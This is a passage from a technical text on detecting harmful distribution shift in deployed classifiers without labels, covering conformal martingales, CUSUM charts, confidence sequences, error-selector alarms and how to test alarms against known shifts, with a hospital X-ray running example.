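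While exchangeability holds, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The martingale is the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 and bets that they are not. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use the bet

new wealth = old wealth × (1 + ε(p − 0.5))

where the gambler chooses ε before seeing p. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.2 multiplies wealth by 1.3 and a p-value of 0.8 multiplies it by 0.7. These bets are fair under exchangeability, so wealth has no tendency to grow. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches c is at most 1/c. If the alarm sounds at a wealth of 100, the chance that it ever sounds while nothing changes is at most 1%, however long it runs. If every p-value were 0.2 after a shift, wealth would pass 100 within 18 films. Confidence sequences, which the next chapter explains, give a similar lasting guarantee for an error rate.

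A martingale needs labels if its score is based on the probability of the correct class. The martingales in *Testing for concept shift online* (2020), which can detect concept shift, also need labels because they compare each case only with others that have the same label. Scores based on entropy or distance to the nearest reference case can be computed without labels. For instance, *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) uses a betting martingale to test whether a classifier's entropies still follow their reference distribution.

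The 1/c limit applies only when nothing has changed, so it doesn't cover alarms after a harmless change. Podkopaev and Ramdas showed that conformal martingales don't generally separate harmful shifts from benign ones. The martingales can also miss a harmful shift that is present from the first day, because the usual version adds each new case to the comparison sample, and cases from a stream that has already shifted look normal beside each other. Even when the shift came soon after deployment, many of the martingales in their simulations missed it.

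*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) explains that keeping the reference sample fixed avoids this contamination. But any chance difference between the fixed sample and the full population then looks like a permanent shift. One remedy is to charge the gambler for every bet, based on how large that difference might be. With 1,000 reference films and 95% confidence, a standard formula gives a margin of √(ln(2/0.05)/2,000) = 0.043. Wealth then tends to grow only if the average p-value moves more than 0.043 away from 0.5, so a change in the scores that moves it less may never set off the alarm.

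The charge also slows the response to late shifts, because the gambler loses money during the normal period and must win it back. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, found that the typical delay of an earlier method grew about ninefold when the shift came after 4,000 normal cases. They divide the starting money among many gamblers who begin betting at different times, so one who starts just after the shift has lost nothing. After 4,000 to 8,000 normal cases (one or two months of films at the hospital), their method detected shifts two to five times faster. It needs no labels when the score is entropy, but it still tests for a change in the scores, not a rise in error.

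### Ignoring shifts that the model can handle

WATCH is designed to avoid raising an alarm when a covariate shift does no harm. It runs two martingales, one of which uses only the inputs and scores each one by its distance to the nearest earlier inputs. When this martingale grows large enough, WATCH reweights the reference cases to match the new inputs, much as PAPE does.

The main martingale then uses these weights to compute its p-values. It tests whether the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged and the weights are accurate. Its scores compare predictions with true labels, so it requires those labels during monitoring.

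| Martingale on inputs | Main martingale | Diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grows | Stays low | Harmless covariate shift |
| Grows | Sounds the alarm | Covariate shift too extreme to adapt to |
| Stays low | Sounds the alarm | Concept shift |

A hospital without labels can compute only the left-hand column. It could not tell a harmless covariate shift from an extreme one, and it would not notice the concept shift.

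With labels, WATCH worked well in tests. Prinster and colleagues introduced a covariate shift into US medical spending data after the 500th of 3,000 cases. Coverage stayed at or above its 90% target, but an ordinary martingale still raised an alarm, while WATCH did not. For concept shifts in three datasets, WATCH had an average detection delay of 116 to 190 cases, compared with 537 to 803 for a test from Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks coverage. Ordinary martingales were just as fast as WATCH, so the benefit of its weights is that they prevent unnecessary alarms.

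### Widening the sets, and whether that is an alarm

Some methods try to restore coverage after a shift by widening the prediction sets. If the sets widen only when the model is failing, the widening could serve as an alarm.

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjusts the sets after each label arrives:

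α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, α_t is the rate used to build the current set, and err_t is 1 if that set missed the true label and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.10 and a step size γ of 0.005, a miss lowers α_t by 0.0045 and widens later sets. A set that contains the true label raises α_t by 0.0005, so nine of these offset one miss.

The long-run miss rate approaches the target under any kind of shift, but the guarantee is useful only after many cases. If α_t starts at 0.10, the average miss rate over T cases is within 0.905/(0.005 × T) of the target. This bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 after 10,000.

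A steady fall in α_t indicates that the sets have been missing the true outcome too often. But α_t is calculated from labels, which the hospital could use to measure error directly. If labels take eight weeks to arrive, the sets are also adjusting to conditions eight weeks old. Gibbs and Candès (2023) discuss the criticism that the method may reach its target coverage by alternating between sets that are too wide and too narrow. Their newer version runs several step sizes in parallel and gives more weight to those that have worked best recently.

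Restoring coverage can also make prediction sets so large that they are almost useless. In Lee's study, adaptive conformal inference raised coverage by 48 to 72 points in the three worst tasks, but the sets for sales group grew to include 74–89% of the 459 possible classes.

Kasa and colleagues use the model's uncertainty to widen prediction sets without needing labels. For a coverage target of 90%, they compute the predictive entropy of every input in the window and take the 90th percentile, u. They multiply every class probability by u, or by u² for a stronger effect, before comparing it with the threshold. If u is 1.5 and the ordinary sets keep classes with a probability of at least 0.30, the stronger version keeps those with at least 0.13. The multiplier is never less than 1, so sets can't shrink. The table gives results for the stronger version.

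| Shifted data | Ordinary coverage | Coverage after widening | Ordinary set size | Set size after widening |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New photographs, same classes | 0.81 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 7.6 |
| Artistic renditions | 0.50 | 0.72 | 3.4 | 23.3 |
| Photographs that fool classifiers | 0.03 | 0.27 | 3.4 | 15.1 |
| Satellite images | 0.87 | 0.96 | 6.2 | 15.3 |

These sets grow more under shift than the ordinary ones do, but not in proportion to the loss of coverage. They grew about sevenfold on the artistic renditions and only about fourfold on the photographs that fool classifiers, where coverage was far worse. On satellite images they more than doubled, although the ordinary sets' coverage was only 3 points below target.

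The amount of widening depends only on entropy, so as an alarm it adds nothing to entropy and would fail in the same circumstances. In Lee's three worst tasks, where average entropy fell, the method would probably have widened the sets little, if at all. It would never widen the sets for the hospital's two-class classifier, because entropy with two classes is at most 0.69 nats, which keeps the multiplier at 1.

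A second version also updates the model on the unlabelled data to reduce its entropy. Under gradually changing image corruption, it reached coverage of 0.88 with an average of 22 labels per set, while four methods that used true labels reached 0.90 with 101 to 417. Operators who use this version should compute any entropy alarm from the original model, because the updates themselves lower entropy.

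### Auditing a model with a few new labels

Average coverage can hide a failure on a minority of patients. If 10% of the films come from a new hospital, and coverage is 60% on those films and 93.3% on the rest, the average is still 90%. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a small labelled sample from the current population.

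They split the sample in two and train an audit model on one part to predict whether the deployed classifier is right about a given input. The audit model can use the input and signals from earlier chapters, such as confidence, entropy, ensemble disagreement and OOD scores. If the classifier predicts pneumonia and the audit model gives that prediction a 60% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 0.60 for pneumonia and 0.40 for no pneumonia. They then use the other part to calibrate prediction sets based on these probabilities.

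One test used tissue images from Camelyon17, with 90% from the classifier's original hospital and 10% from another. The labelled samples ranged from 200 to 2,000 images, and results were averaged over 30 runs with 1,000 test images each. Every method, including ordinary split conformal prediction, reached the 90% coverage target on average. But the ordinary sets' coverage was well below 90% on the images where the classifier was least reliable. The audited sets covered more of those images and were about the same size overall. Retraining the classifier on the same labels gave overly large sets that didn't distinguish reliable cases from unreliable ones.

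The audit model may be poor when labels are very scarce, especially as it can learn from only part of the sample. Even 200 labels are enough to check the error rate directly. About 20 of 200 predictions would be wrong at the hospital's reference error of 0.10, and about 40 at 0.20, a difference well beyond chance. The audit model can then help find which films are at risk. Averaging its outputs over later unlabelled films would also give an accuracy estimate, but one that the hospital could rely on only until the next distribution shift.

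## Turning scores into an alarm that runs over time

Each signal described so far produces a number for one film or one window. A hospital that monitors its classifier for years computes that number repeatedly and acts whenever it crosses a threshold. The alarm rule has to account for these repeated checks.

### Why a weekly test fails

Suppose the hospital compares each week's mean confidence with the reference data, with a 5% chance of a false alarm per test. If the weeks are independent, it has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm in a year when nothing changes.

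The weekly tests are not fully independent, because they all use the same reference films. If there are as many reference films as films in a week, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is a little under half, but the false alarms come in clusters. If the reference films happen to have a mean confidence two standard errors above the true average, about 37% of weeks will give a false alarm for as long as the hospital keeps that reference set.

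Repeated checks raise the chance of an error even when each check pools all the data since deployment. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a monitor that recomputes an ordinary lower confidence bound on an average as cases arrive. At any single sample size chosen in advance, the bound was wrong about 10% of the time, as intended. When they checked it continuously, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once quickly rose above 10%.

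The hospital could divide its 5% allowance by 52 and run each weekly test at about 0.1%, which moves the line from 1.6 to 3.1 standard errors. The allowance then runs out after a year. To continue indefinitely, the hospital has to give each new test a smaller share than the last. Podkopaev and Ramdas considered halving the share each time, or making it proportional to 1/i² for test number i. With a total of 5%, the line for week 52 would be at 8.5 standard errors under the halving rule and 4.2 under the 1/i² rule. These corrections are also stricter than necessary if the tests use accumulating data, because consecutive tests then share most of their cases.

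### The window, the reference period and the statistic

Suppose confidence varies between films with a standard deviation of 0.095. The mean of n films then has a standard error of 0.095/√n, which is 0.003 for a week's 1,000 films and 0.008 for a day's 143. The fall of 0.06 in the running example would be obvious within a day. Longer windows reveal smaller changes, but they average films from after a sudden change with films from before it. In a rolling four-week window, the mean would have fallen by only 0.015 one week after the shift. Windows of whole weeks avoid alarms caused by a different mix of patients at weekends.

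A monitor can compare each window with a fixed reference period or with the weeks just before it. Comparing with recent weeks misses slow changes. If mean confidence falls by 0.002 a week, it drops 0.06 in thirty weeks, but the difference between consecutive weeks is only half its standard error. A fixed reference period can reveal the slow decline, but it may set off an alarm every winter if the hospital collected the reference films in summer. As with OOD scores, the reference films should not come from the model's training data. *Uncertainty-Based Drift Detection*, part of the documentation for the software tool DataEval, notes that models are usually more confident on their training data, so every later week would look like a decline.

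The choice of statistic determines which changes an alarm can detect. Suppose 1,000 films each have a confidence of 0.94, and then 100 fall to 0.67 while the other 900 rise to 0.97. The mean is still 0.94, but the share of films below 0.80 has risen from zero to 10%. A test on the whole distribution, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, would also detect this change. Such a test responds to rises in confidence as well as falls. That would have helped with the supply-chain models whose entropy fell as their coverage collapsed, but it also raises alarms when a model becomes more confident for good reason.

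### A CUSUM chart on mean confidence

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart adds up shortfalls from week to week, so it can detect a lasting change too small to stand out in any one week. If c_t is the mean confidence in week t, the sum is

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + 0.94 − c_t − k)

and the alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a limit h. The allowance k pulls the sum back towards zero in normal weeks. Common choices are half a standard error for k and five standard errors for h, which are 0.0015 and 0.015 here. The table follows the running example, with the shift in week 5.

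| Week | Mean confidence | 0.94 − c_t − k | S_t |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.941 | −0.0025 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.938 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 3 | 0.942 | −0.0035 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.937 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| 5 | 0.880 | 0.0585 | 0.0600 |

The alarm sounds in the first week after the shift, with the sum at four times the limit. If 0.94 is exactly the long-run mean, these settings give a false alarm about once every 930 weeks on average. But a mean estimated from 1,000 reference films has a standard error of 0.003. About one time in six, the estimate will be at least one standard error too high, and the first false alarm will then come within about ten weeks on average. The hospital needs a larger reference set or a larger k.

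The chart flags a harmless change just as quickly. If a software update rescales the scores and lowers mean confidence from 0.94 to 0.92 without changing any prediction, the alarm goes off in the first week, or in the second if mean confidence falls only to 0.93.

Such a chart would raise an alarm even for the classifier that relied on scanner markers. When its error doubled, its mean confidence fell only from 0.972 to 0.962, but its confidence varies so little between films that this fall is about ten standard errors. With k and h set for this classifier, the alarm would sound within a week. It would also sound if the hospital stopped printing markers, even though that change raised accuracy to 1.00.

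With 1,000 films a week, the chart is sensitive enough, but it is hard to decide what an alarm means. The hospital could try to build its tolerance into the chart by setting k to 0.05, treating each point of lost confidence as a point of lost accuracy. The alarm in the running example would then sound in the second week, and small software updates would no longer set it off. But the chart would also miss the marker classifier's doubled error, which lowers its mean confidence by 0.01. A software update could lower it by the same amount, so no choice of k and h would separate the two cases.

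### Drift detectors that use uncertainty instead of errors

Researchers who study data streams had detectors for rising error rates long before they had any that work without labels. In *Detecting Concept Drift With Neural Network Model Uncertainty*, Baier, Schlör and colleagues (2021) gave an existing detector, ADWIN, a measure of model uncertainty in place of a record of right and wrong predictions. The measure was each case's predictive entropy, averaged over 50 passes of Monte Carlo dropout. ADWIN accepts any number as input. It stores recent values in a window and, after each new one, tries splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than its sensitivity setting allows, it signals a drift and discards the older part.

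Baier and colleagues trained a network on the first 5% of each stream and used the next 10% to set the drift detector's sensitivity, aiming for exactly one detected drift in that stretch. Each time the detector later signaled drift, they obtained labels for the latest cases, equal to 1% of the stream, and retrained the network. They reported that this method beat other strategies with limited labels on two synthetic and ten real datasets. They acknowledged that the method misses concept shift when the inputs stay the same, and assumed that this is rare.

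Choosing the sensitivity this way doesn't control false alarms, because nobody checks whether the drift found in the tuning stretch raised the model's error. *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift* tested the same approach, and its sensitivity settings ranged from 0.1 to 10⁻²⁰ depending on the stream. ADWIN's theory links this setting to the false alarm rate, but when it varies this widely, it is in effect only a tuning parameter.

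The same study tested whether the detector's alarms came at good times to retrain, by comparing retraining after each alarm with the same number of retrainings at equal intervals. The table gives results for the SWAG measure of uncertainty, with performance measured by Matthews correlation, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for chance.

| Stream | Alarms | No retraining | Retraining after alarms | Compared with equal intervals |
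| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas sensors | 52 | 0.30 | 0.46 | Better |
| Electricity prices | 7 | 0.19 | 0.42 | Better |
| Outdoor images in changing weather | 52 | 0.52 | 0.54 | Similar |
| Insects, abrupt drift | 6 | 0.48 | 0.51 | Better |
| Insects, incremental drift | 4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | Similar |
| Insects, incremental and abrupt drift | 25 | 0.30 | 0.45 | Worse |
| Insects, incremental and recurring drift | 21 | 0.16 | 0.30 | Worse |

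On four of the seven streams, retraining on a fixed schedule did at least as well as retraining when the detector raised an alarm. On the outdoor images, 52 retrainings raised performance by only 0.02, so many of those alarms probably didn't correspond to a problem that new labels could fix. The test measures how much retraining helped, not whether each alarm followed a rise in error.

Later versions mostly keep the design but change the source of uncertainty. *Concept Drift Detection using Ensemble of Integrally Private Models* (2024) uses the spread of predictions in an ensemble whose members protect the privacy of the training data. DataEval compares the distribution of entropy in new data with that in reference data. According to DataEval, this method may miss drift if the model stays confident when it is wrong.

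### Confidence sequences and e-processes

Two statistical tools can limit the chance of an alarm while a model's error stays within the tolerance, even if the monitor checks after every case. A CUSUM chart or ADWIN does not provide this limit when it runs on uncertainty.

An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each new case, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the operator can check the results as often as they like and stop at any time. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones. For one common type, they are about 1.5 times as wide at the sample size the sequence is tuned for, and the ratio is larger at other sample sizes.

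An e-process is a running score of the evidence against a hypothesis, such as "the error has not risen beyond the tolerance". Like the gambler's wealth in the previous chapter, it starts at 1 and is not expected to grow while the hypothesis is true, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. If we test every possible error rate this way, the rates not yet rejected at each point in time form a confidence sequence.

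In *Which Loans, Not How Many*, Xu (2026) monitored models that predict which American mortgages borrowers will repay early. Each month's factor is the probability of that month's outcomes if the calibration slope has fallen, divided by their probability if it has not. If the outcomes were 1.5 times as probable under a fallen slope every month, the product of these factors would pass 20 in the eighth month. The calculation needs labels because it uses the outcome of each loan.

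### Tracking the error itself

Podkopaev and Ramdas apply confidence sequences to the error rate. Their method also needs labels, but the label-free designs build on it. Their alarm sounds when

lower bound on the running error > upper bound on the reference error + ε

where the running error is the average since monitoring began. The lower bound comes from a confidence sequence and the upper bound from an ordinary interval. If each bound has a 2.5% chance of failing, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

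The guarantee requires independent cases and an error measure with a fixed range, such as 0 for right and 1 for wrong. It holds for any type of shift, including concept shift. If the films aren't independent, for example because ten come from one patient, the bound counts the same evidence several times and false alarms become more likely. If labels arrive only for patients whom doctors sent for further tests, the guarantee applies only to the error on those patients.

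In one test, Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted pictures of handwritten digits and set the tolerance at 0.10. Only shifting the digit within the picture consistently set off the alarm, although a person would arguably find this the mildest distortion. Some of the more visible distortions did not hurt the network's performance.

The delay depends on when the shift happens. In one of their simulations, the upper bound from 1,000 reference cases was about 0.025 above the measured error. At the hospital, this would put the limit at 0.10 + 0.025 + 0.05 = 0.175. If the error is 0.20 from the first day, and the confidence sequence extends three standard errors below the average, the alarm goes off after about 2,300 labelled films. If the error rises to 0.20 after 50 normal weeks, the running average needs another 150 weeks just to reach 0.175.

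*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) measured the alarm's delay on photographs with gradually increasing noise, using one label per time step. The error passed the limit at about step 600, and the alarm sounded at about step 800. The test accepted a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a hospital that insisted on 5% would wait longer.

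### Predicting which cases are wrong

To do without labels during deployment, Amoukou and colleagues replace the true errors with predicted ones:

1. Train a second model, on labelled cases, to predict the first model's error from the input.
2. On other labelled reference cases, choose a cut-off for the predicted error. Cases above the cut-off are "selected". The cut-off should select as many real errors as possible while keeping correct predictions below 20% of the selected cases.
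3. In deployment, track the share of cases selected since monitoring began.
4. Subtract the share of reference cases that were selected although the prediction was right. Sound the alarm if a lower bound on the result exceeds an upper bound on the reference error plus ε.

The error predictor doesn't have to be accurate. In the main tests on tabular data, it explained only 10–26% of the variation in error, but most of the selected cases were still real errors, because ranking cases roughly is easier than predicting the size of each error.

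The false alarm guarantee assumes that the share of cases selected by mistake is no higher in deployment than in the reference data. The table shows an example with the X-ray classifier and a limit of 0.15, leaving out the allowances for chance.

| Per 1,000 films | Reference data | Harmful shift | Harmless new scanner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Selected, prediction wrong | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Selected, prediction right | 15 | 15 | 115 |
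| Not selected, prediction wrong | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| True error | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Share selected minus 0.015 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

The assumption holds in the harmful week, but the alarm doesn't go off because the selector finds only 60% of the errors. With the new scanner, the assumption fails because the selector picks out 100 extra films that the classifier reads correctly, and this causes a false alarm.

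Amoukou and colleagues also offer a more sensitive rule that compares the result with the share of reference cases that were both selected and wrong. This lowers the limit to 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11, which is low enough to catch the harmful shift. But the guarantee now covers a rise in selected errors, not in all errors. If the selector started to find 95% of errors instead of 60%, an overall error rate of only 0.12 would set off the alarm.

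Most of the reported results use the sensitive rule. The stricter rule gave fewer false alarms but missed far more shifts, including every one in a dataset of California house prices.

The assumption about mistaken selections held in only about half of the shifts tested. When it failed, the excess was often less than 0.01, which the paper considers small. For a hospital with a tolerance of 0.05, however, an excess of 0.01 would be a fifth of the tolerance.

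Their largest test on natural shifts used US census data. They trained a model for each state on 2014 data and applied it to the other states and later years. The shift started at case 3,300, and the average alarm came 427 cases later. The sensitive rule detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors, without a selector, detected 1% of harmful shifts. These figures are for a tolerance of zero, where even a small rise counts as harmful, so some of the missed shifts may have mattered little.

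Amoukou and colleagues also compared their method with Detectron, which trains new critics for each batch. They used US health survey data with no shift in the first 1,300 cases.

| Cases in deployment | Harmful shifts found, Detectron | False share of alarms, Detectron | Harmful shifts found, selector | False share of alarms, selector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
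| 3,500 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| 8,593 | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.04 |

Detectron found almost every harmful shift, but most of its alarms were false. After 100 cases, when nothing had changed, it had raised an alarm in 1,126 of 1,700 runs. Detectron is designed to have a fixed false alarm rate, so the set-up probably didn't suit it. A later chapter describes a test of a similar selector on chest X-rays.

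### Using the model's own confidence

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, omit the second model and select cases by the first model's confidence. They designed the method for test-time adaptation, in which a model keeps updating itself on unlabelled data. These updates can make the model worse, and in extreme cases it ends up predicting the same class for every input.

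They choose the confidence cut-off that best separates right from wrong predictions on 1,000 labelled reference cases, and recompute it on the same cases after every update of the model. The estimate of the running error is

share of deployment cases below the cut-off − share of reference cases that were below it but right

The alarm sounds when a lower bound on this estimate exceeds the upper bound on the reference error plus ε.

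The guarantee needs a weaker assumption than that of Amoukou and colleagues. Mistaken selections may increase, as long as the increase is no larger than the number of errors the cut-off misses. If the new scanner had caused 30 extra mistaken selections instead of 100, the 40 missed errors would have outnumbered them, and there would have been no false alarm. With 100, the weaker assumption fails too.

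When the quantity of interest is the error rate, the assumption is mathematically equivalent to requiring that the estimate not exceed the true error. The guarantee is therefore that there will be no false alarms as long as the estimate is not too high, and an operator needs labels to check this condition. A concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged doesn't violate the condition, but the alarm doesn't go off.

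In the tests, the assumption mostly held for models that updated themselves, but it failed throughout for a fixed model under the heaviest image noise. Schirmer and colleagues attribute this to the fixed model's cut-off, which never changes, and leave that case to future work. Most hospital classifiers are fixed, so this is the case that matters for them. The error had risen in that test, so an alarm was justified, but an estimate that is too high could cause a false alarm after a milder shift.

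The alarm sounded within 800 images (25 batches of 32) under the heaviest noise for every updating method. It stayed silent on unchanged images and on satellite images where the error rose but stayed within the tolerance. It also sounded when a learning rate that was too high had reduced a model to predicting a single class. These tests allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm.

Averaging 1 − confidence and treating the result as the error did much worse. As noise gradually increased, that rule missed the harmful rise in error in three of four comparisons. The energy score again worked less well than confidence, this time as the selector. But for methods that update only a network's last layer, confidence failed to trigger the alarm under severe noise, and distance to the nearest class prototype worked better.

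Slower shifts are harder to detect. When Zhang and colleagues ran the label-free method on a fixed classifier with gradually increasing noise, it never raised an alarm. Tracking the error with one label per step raised an alarm after about 200 steps, and a method that combines a few labels with unlabelled data was slightly faster. Zhang and colleagues developed the combined method themselves, and they tested the label-free method on a kind of model it wasn't built for, but the fixed classifier is still the more relevant test for a hospital.

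### Why the guarantees cost sensitivity

A rule that almost never raises a false alarm must make allowances for as much of the evidence as chance could reasonably explain. For the stricter rule of Amoukou and colleagues, these allowances add up quickly. The table uses 1,000 reference films and the selector from the earlier example, which finds 60% of errors. A standard formula then gives a margin of 0.043 for each quantity measured on the reference films. Each row adds one allowance to those above it.

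| Allowance | Error needed before the alarm can sound |
| --- | --- |
| Tolerance only | 0.15 |
| Chance variation in the reference error | 0.19 |
| Errors that the selector misses | 0.32 |
| Chance variation in the reference share of mistaken selections | 0.39 |

The error would have to almost quadruple from 0.10 before the alarm could sound, however many films the hospital had processed since. With 10,000 reference films, the error would have to reach 0.30. Even with unlimited reference films, it would have to reach 0.25, because the selector would still miss 40% of errors. Tighter formulas for the margins help. The more sensitive rule also helps, but it has a weaker guarantee.

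The running average also delays the alarm. The usual remedy is to start a new test at regular intervals and sound the alarm when any of the tests detects a drop. The guarantee then covers the average time to a false alarm rather than the chance of ever having one. Podkopaev and Ramdas note that if each test has a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/0.05 = 20 steps. If the hospital starts a test every week and wants at least 1,000 weeks between false alarms on average, it has to set each test's chance of a false alarm to 0.1%.

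*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) uses a related method to detect rises in a model's error and shows that the expected delay is shorter for larger rises. Schirmer and colleagues suggest a guarantee on the average time between false alarms when a late alarm is much worse than a false one.

Xu applied tests with both kinds of guarantee to loans from January 2016 to August 2025. The test with a single start, which tested for a slope below the tolerance, never reached its threshold of 20. In April 2018, the rule that restarts every month signalled a fall in the slope of a model without updates. This rule tests for any change in the slope, however harmless, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Its guarantee allows a false alarm every 20 months on average, but when Xu simulated the same 116 months with a constant slope, at most about 4% of runs gave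 any alarm.

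## Testing whether the alarm responds to real errors

The guarantees in the last chapter depend on how often a selector or a confidence cut-off is wrong after a shift, and an operator can't check that without labels. But a hospital usually has labels for some earlier shifts in its data, and it can simulate others. It can run the alarm on those shifts with the labels hidden, then use them to check whether the alarm sounded when errors rose.

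### The procedure

1. Choose the measure of error and the tolerance ε.
2. Collect labelled shifts, both past and simulated, and include some that do no harm.
3. Fix the signal, the window size and the threshold using reference data only.
4. For each shift, run the alarm without the labels. Then use the labels to compute the change in error, and record it beside the signal and the alarm's result.
5. If the method needs fitting on shifted data (to find how much accuracy falls per point of confidence, for example), leave out one whole family of shifts, fit on the rest and test on the family left out. Repeat this for every family.

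A family is a group of shifts with the same cause, such as three strengths of blur. A rule fitted on mild and severe blur will probably work on moderate blur, but success there is little evidence that it will work on a new scanner. For the same reason, each shift counts as one observation, however many films it contains.

### Finding shifts with known errors

The best tests use real shifts. For example, the hospital may now have labels for films taken before and after a change of scanner, or for films from another site. There are seldom enough real shifts, so most tests also use simulated ones.

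With tabular data, one can create a shift by changing which real cases appear. Amoukou and colleagues removed 80% of the training cases on one side of a feature's median, so that the model learned little about them, and then gradually brought such cases back in the simulated deployment. Every case kept its true label. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns against altering a feature's values directly, because in a real shift the correct labels might have changed too.

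With images, the usual approach is to alter brightness, contrast or sharpness. Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, tested how well such alterations imitate a change of scanner. They trained 18 pneumonia classifiers, each on chest X-rays from one manufacturer's scanners, and measured how performance changed on the other manufacturer's. Sharpening was the best of five simple alterations, but the performance changes it caused had a correlation of only 0.30 with the real ones. The correlation was 0.93 for images from a generative model that redraws an X-ray as if the other manufacturer's scanner had taken it. In one direction, the real change of scanner improved performance, and the simple alterations did not reproduce that improvement.

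The generative model was trained on images from both scanners, so a hospital couldn't use it to prepare for a scanner that nobody has data from. Redrawn films may also contain small artefacts that set off an OOD alarm. Simple alterations do better in some settings. For models that label every pixel of an image, *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) found correlations of 0.78 to 0.86 between accuracy under synthetic corruption and accuracy in bad real-world conditions.

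A concept shift that leaves the inputs unchanged is also worth including, if only to record that the alarm misses it. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) weakened the simulated effect of one variable on the outcome in 20 steps. The classifier's precision fell substantially, but neither of two standard tests on the inputs gave a reliable alarm.

### Why harmless shifts belong in the test

An alarm that always sounds would detect every harmful shift, so a test also needs benign shifts. *When to Trust a PFN* tested 15 existing signals on seven harmful shifts and seven benign ones, where accuracy rose or fell by less than 4.8 points. It also introduced CALD, which briefly retrains the last part of a model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch, then measures how well the retrained model still performs on labelled reference cases. The table averages the results over the seven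 datasets of each kind.

| Signal | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on benign shifts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| MMD, a general test for changed data | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Confidence | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| CALD, on the model TabICL | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| CALD, on the model TabPFN | 0.77 | 0.53 |

Nearest-neighbour distance does fairly well in the first column, but on average it raised just as many alarms when the shift was harmless. In one of the harmless cases, a change in census data, accuracy rose by 9.4 points, yet 12 of the 15 existing signals raised an alarm every time. Even at its best, CALD raised an alarm on 43% of harmless batches. Nguyen and colleagues likewise tested D3M on both harmless and harmful shifts.

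The same study shows why thresholds and settings have to be fixed before testing. For its main results, the researchers used the known shifted data to help choose CALD's learning rate for each dataset, and they acknowledge that the guarantee on false alarms doesn't cover this. A learning rate fixed in advance gave similar detection on average, and hospitals should go by that result.

The threshold also has to suit the window size. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30-day monitoring cycles and found that the population stability index, a popular measure of change in a feature, gave frequent false alarms with batches below about 200 cases. The number of normal windows used to set the threshold also matters. In *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models*, Darabi, Jalali and colleagues (2026) set alarms for a model that estimates how a radio channel distorts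 a signal. With 100 normal windows, the alarms met their false alarm target in 113 of 135 simulated settings. A threshold that allowed for extreme values met the target in 128 settings with 100 windows and in all 135 with 200.

### Correlation, estimation error and detection rate

Once the hospital has a signal and a change in error for each shift, it can compare them in several ways, which can give very different results. Suppose it tests three estimators on six shifts and tolerates a rise in error of up to 0.05. The actual rise exceeds this tolerance in the last three shifts, so those are harmful. The alarm sounds when the estimated rise exceeds the same tolerance.

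| Shift | True rise in error | Estimator A | Estimator B | Estimator C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New film printer | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Slight rotation | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| Lower resolution | 0.03 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Blur | 0.07 | 0.021 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Noise | 0.10 | 0.030 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| New portable scanner | 0.15 | 0.045 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| **Correlation with true rise** | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
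| **Mean absolute error** | | 0.042 | 0.060 | 0.030 |
| **Harmful shifts detected** | | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| **False alarms** | | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Estimators A and B have perfect correlations but are useless as alarms. A never triggers because it underestimates each rise in error, capturing only three tenths of it, while B always triggers because it adds 0.06 to every estimate. C ranks the harmful shifts in the wrong order, but its alarm is correct every time.

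Correlation measures whether a signal ranks shifts in the right order or varies linearly with the actual drop in performance. That is enough for deciding which of several hospitals to check first, but an alarm also needs estimates of the right size. The hospital could correct A's estimates by dividing them by 0.3, but only if the same ratio held for the next shift, which the test on held-out families checks.

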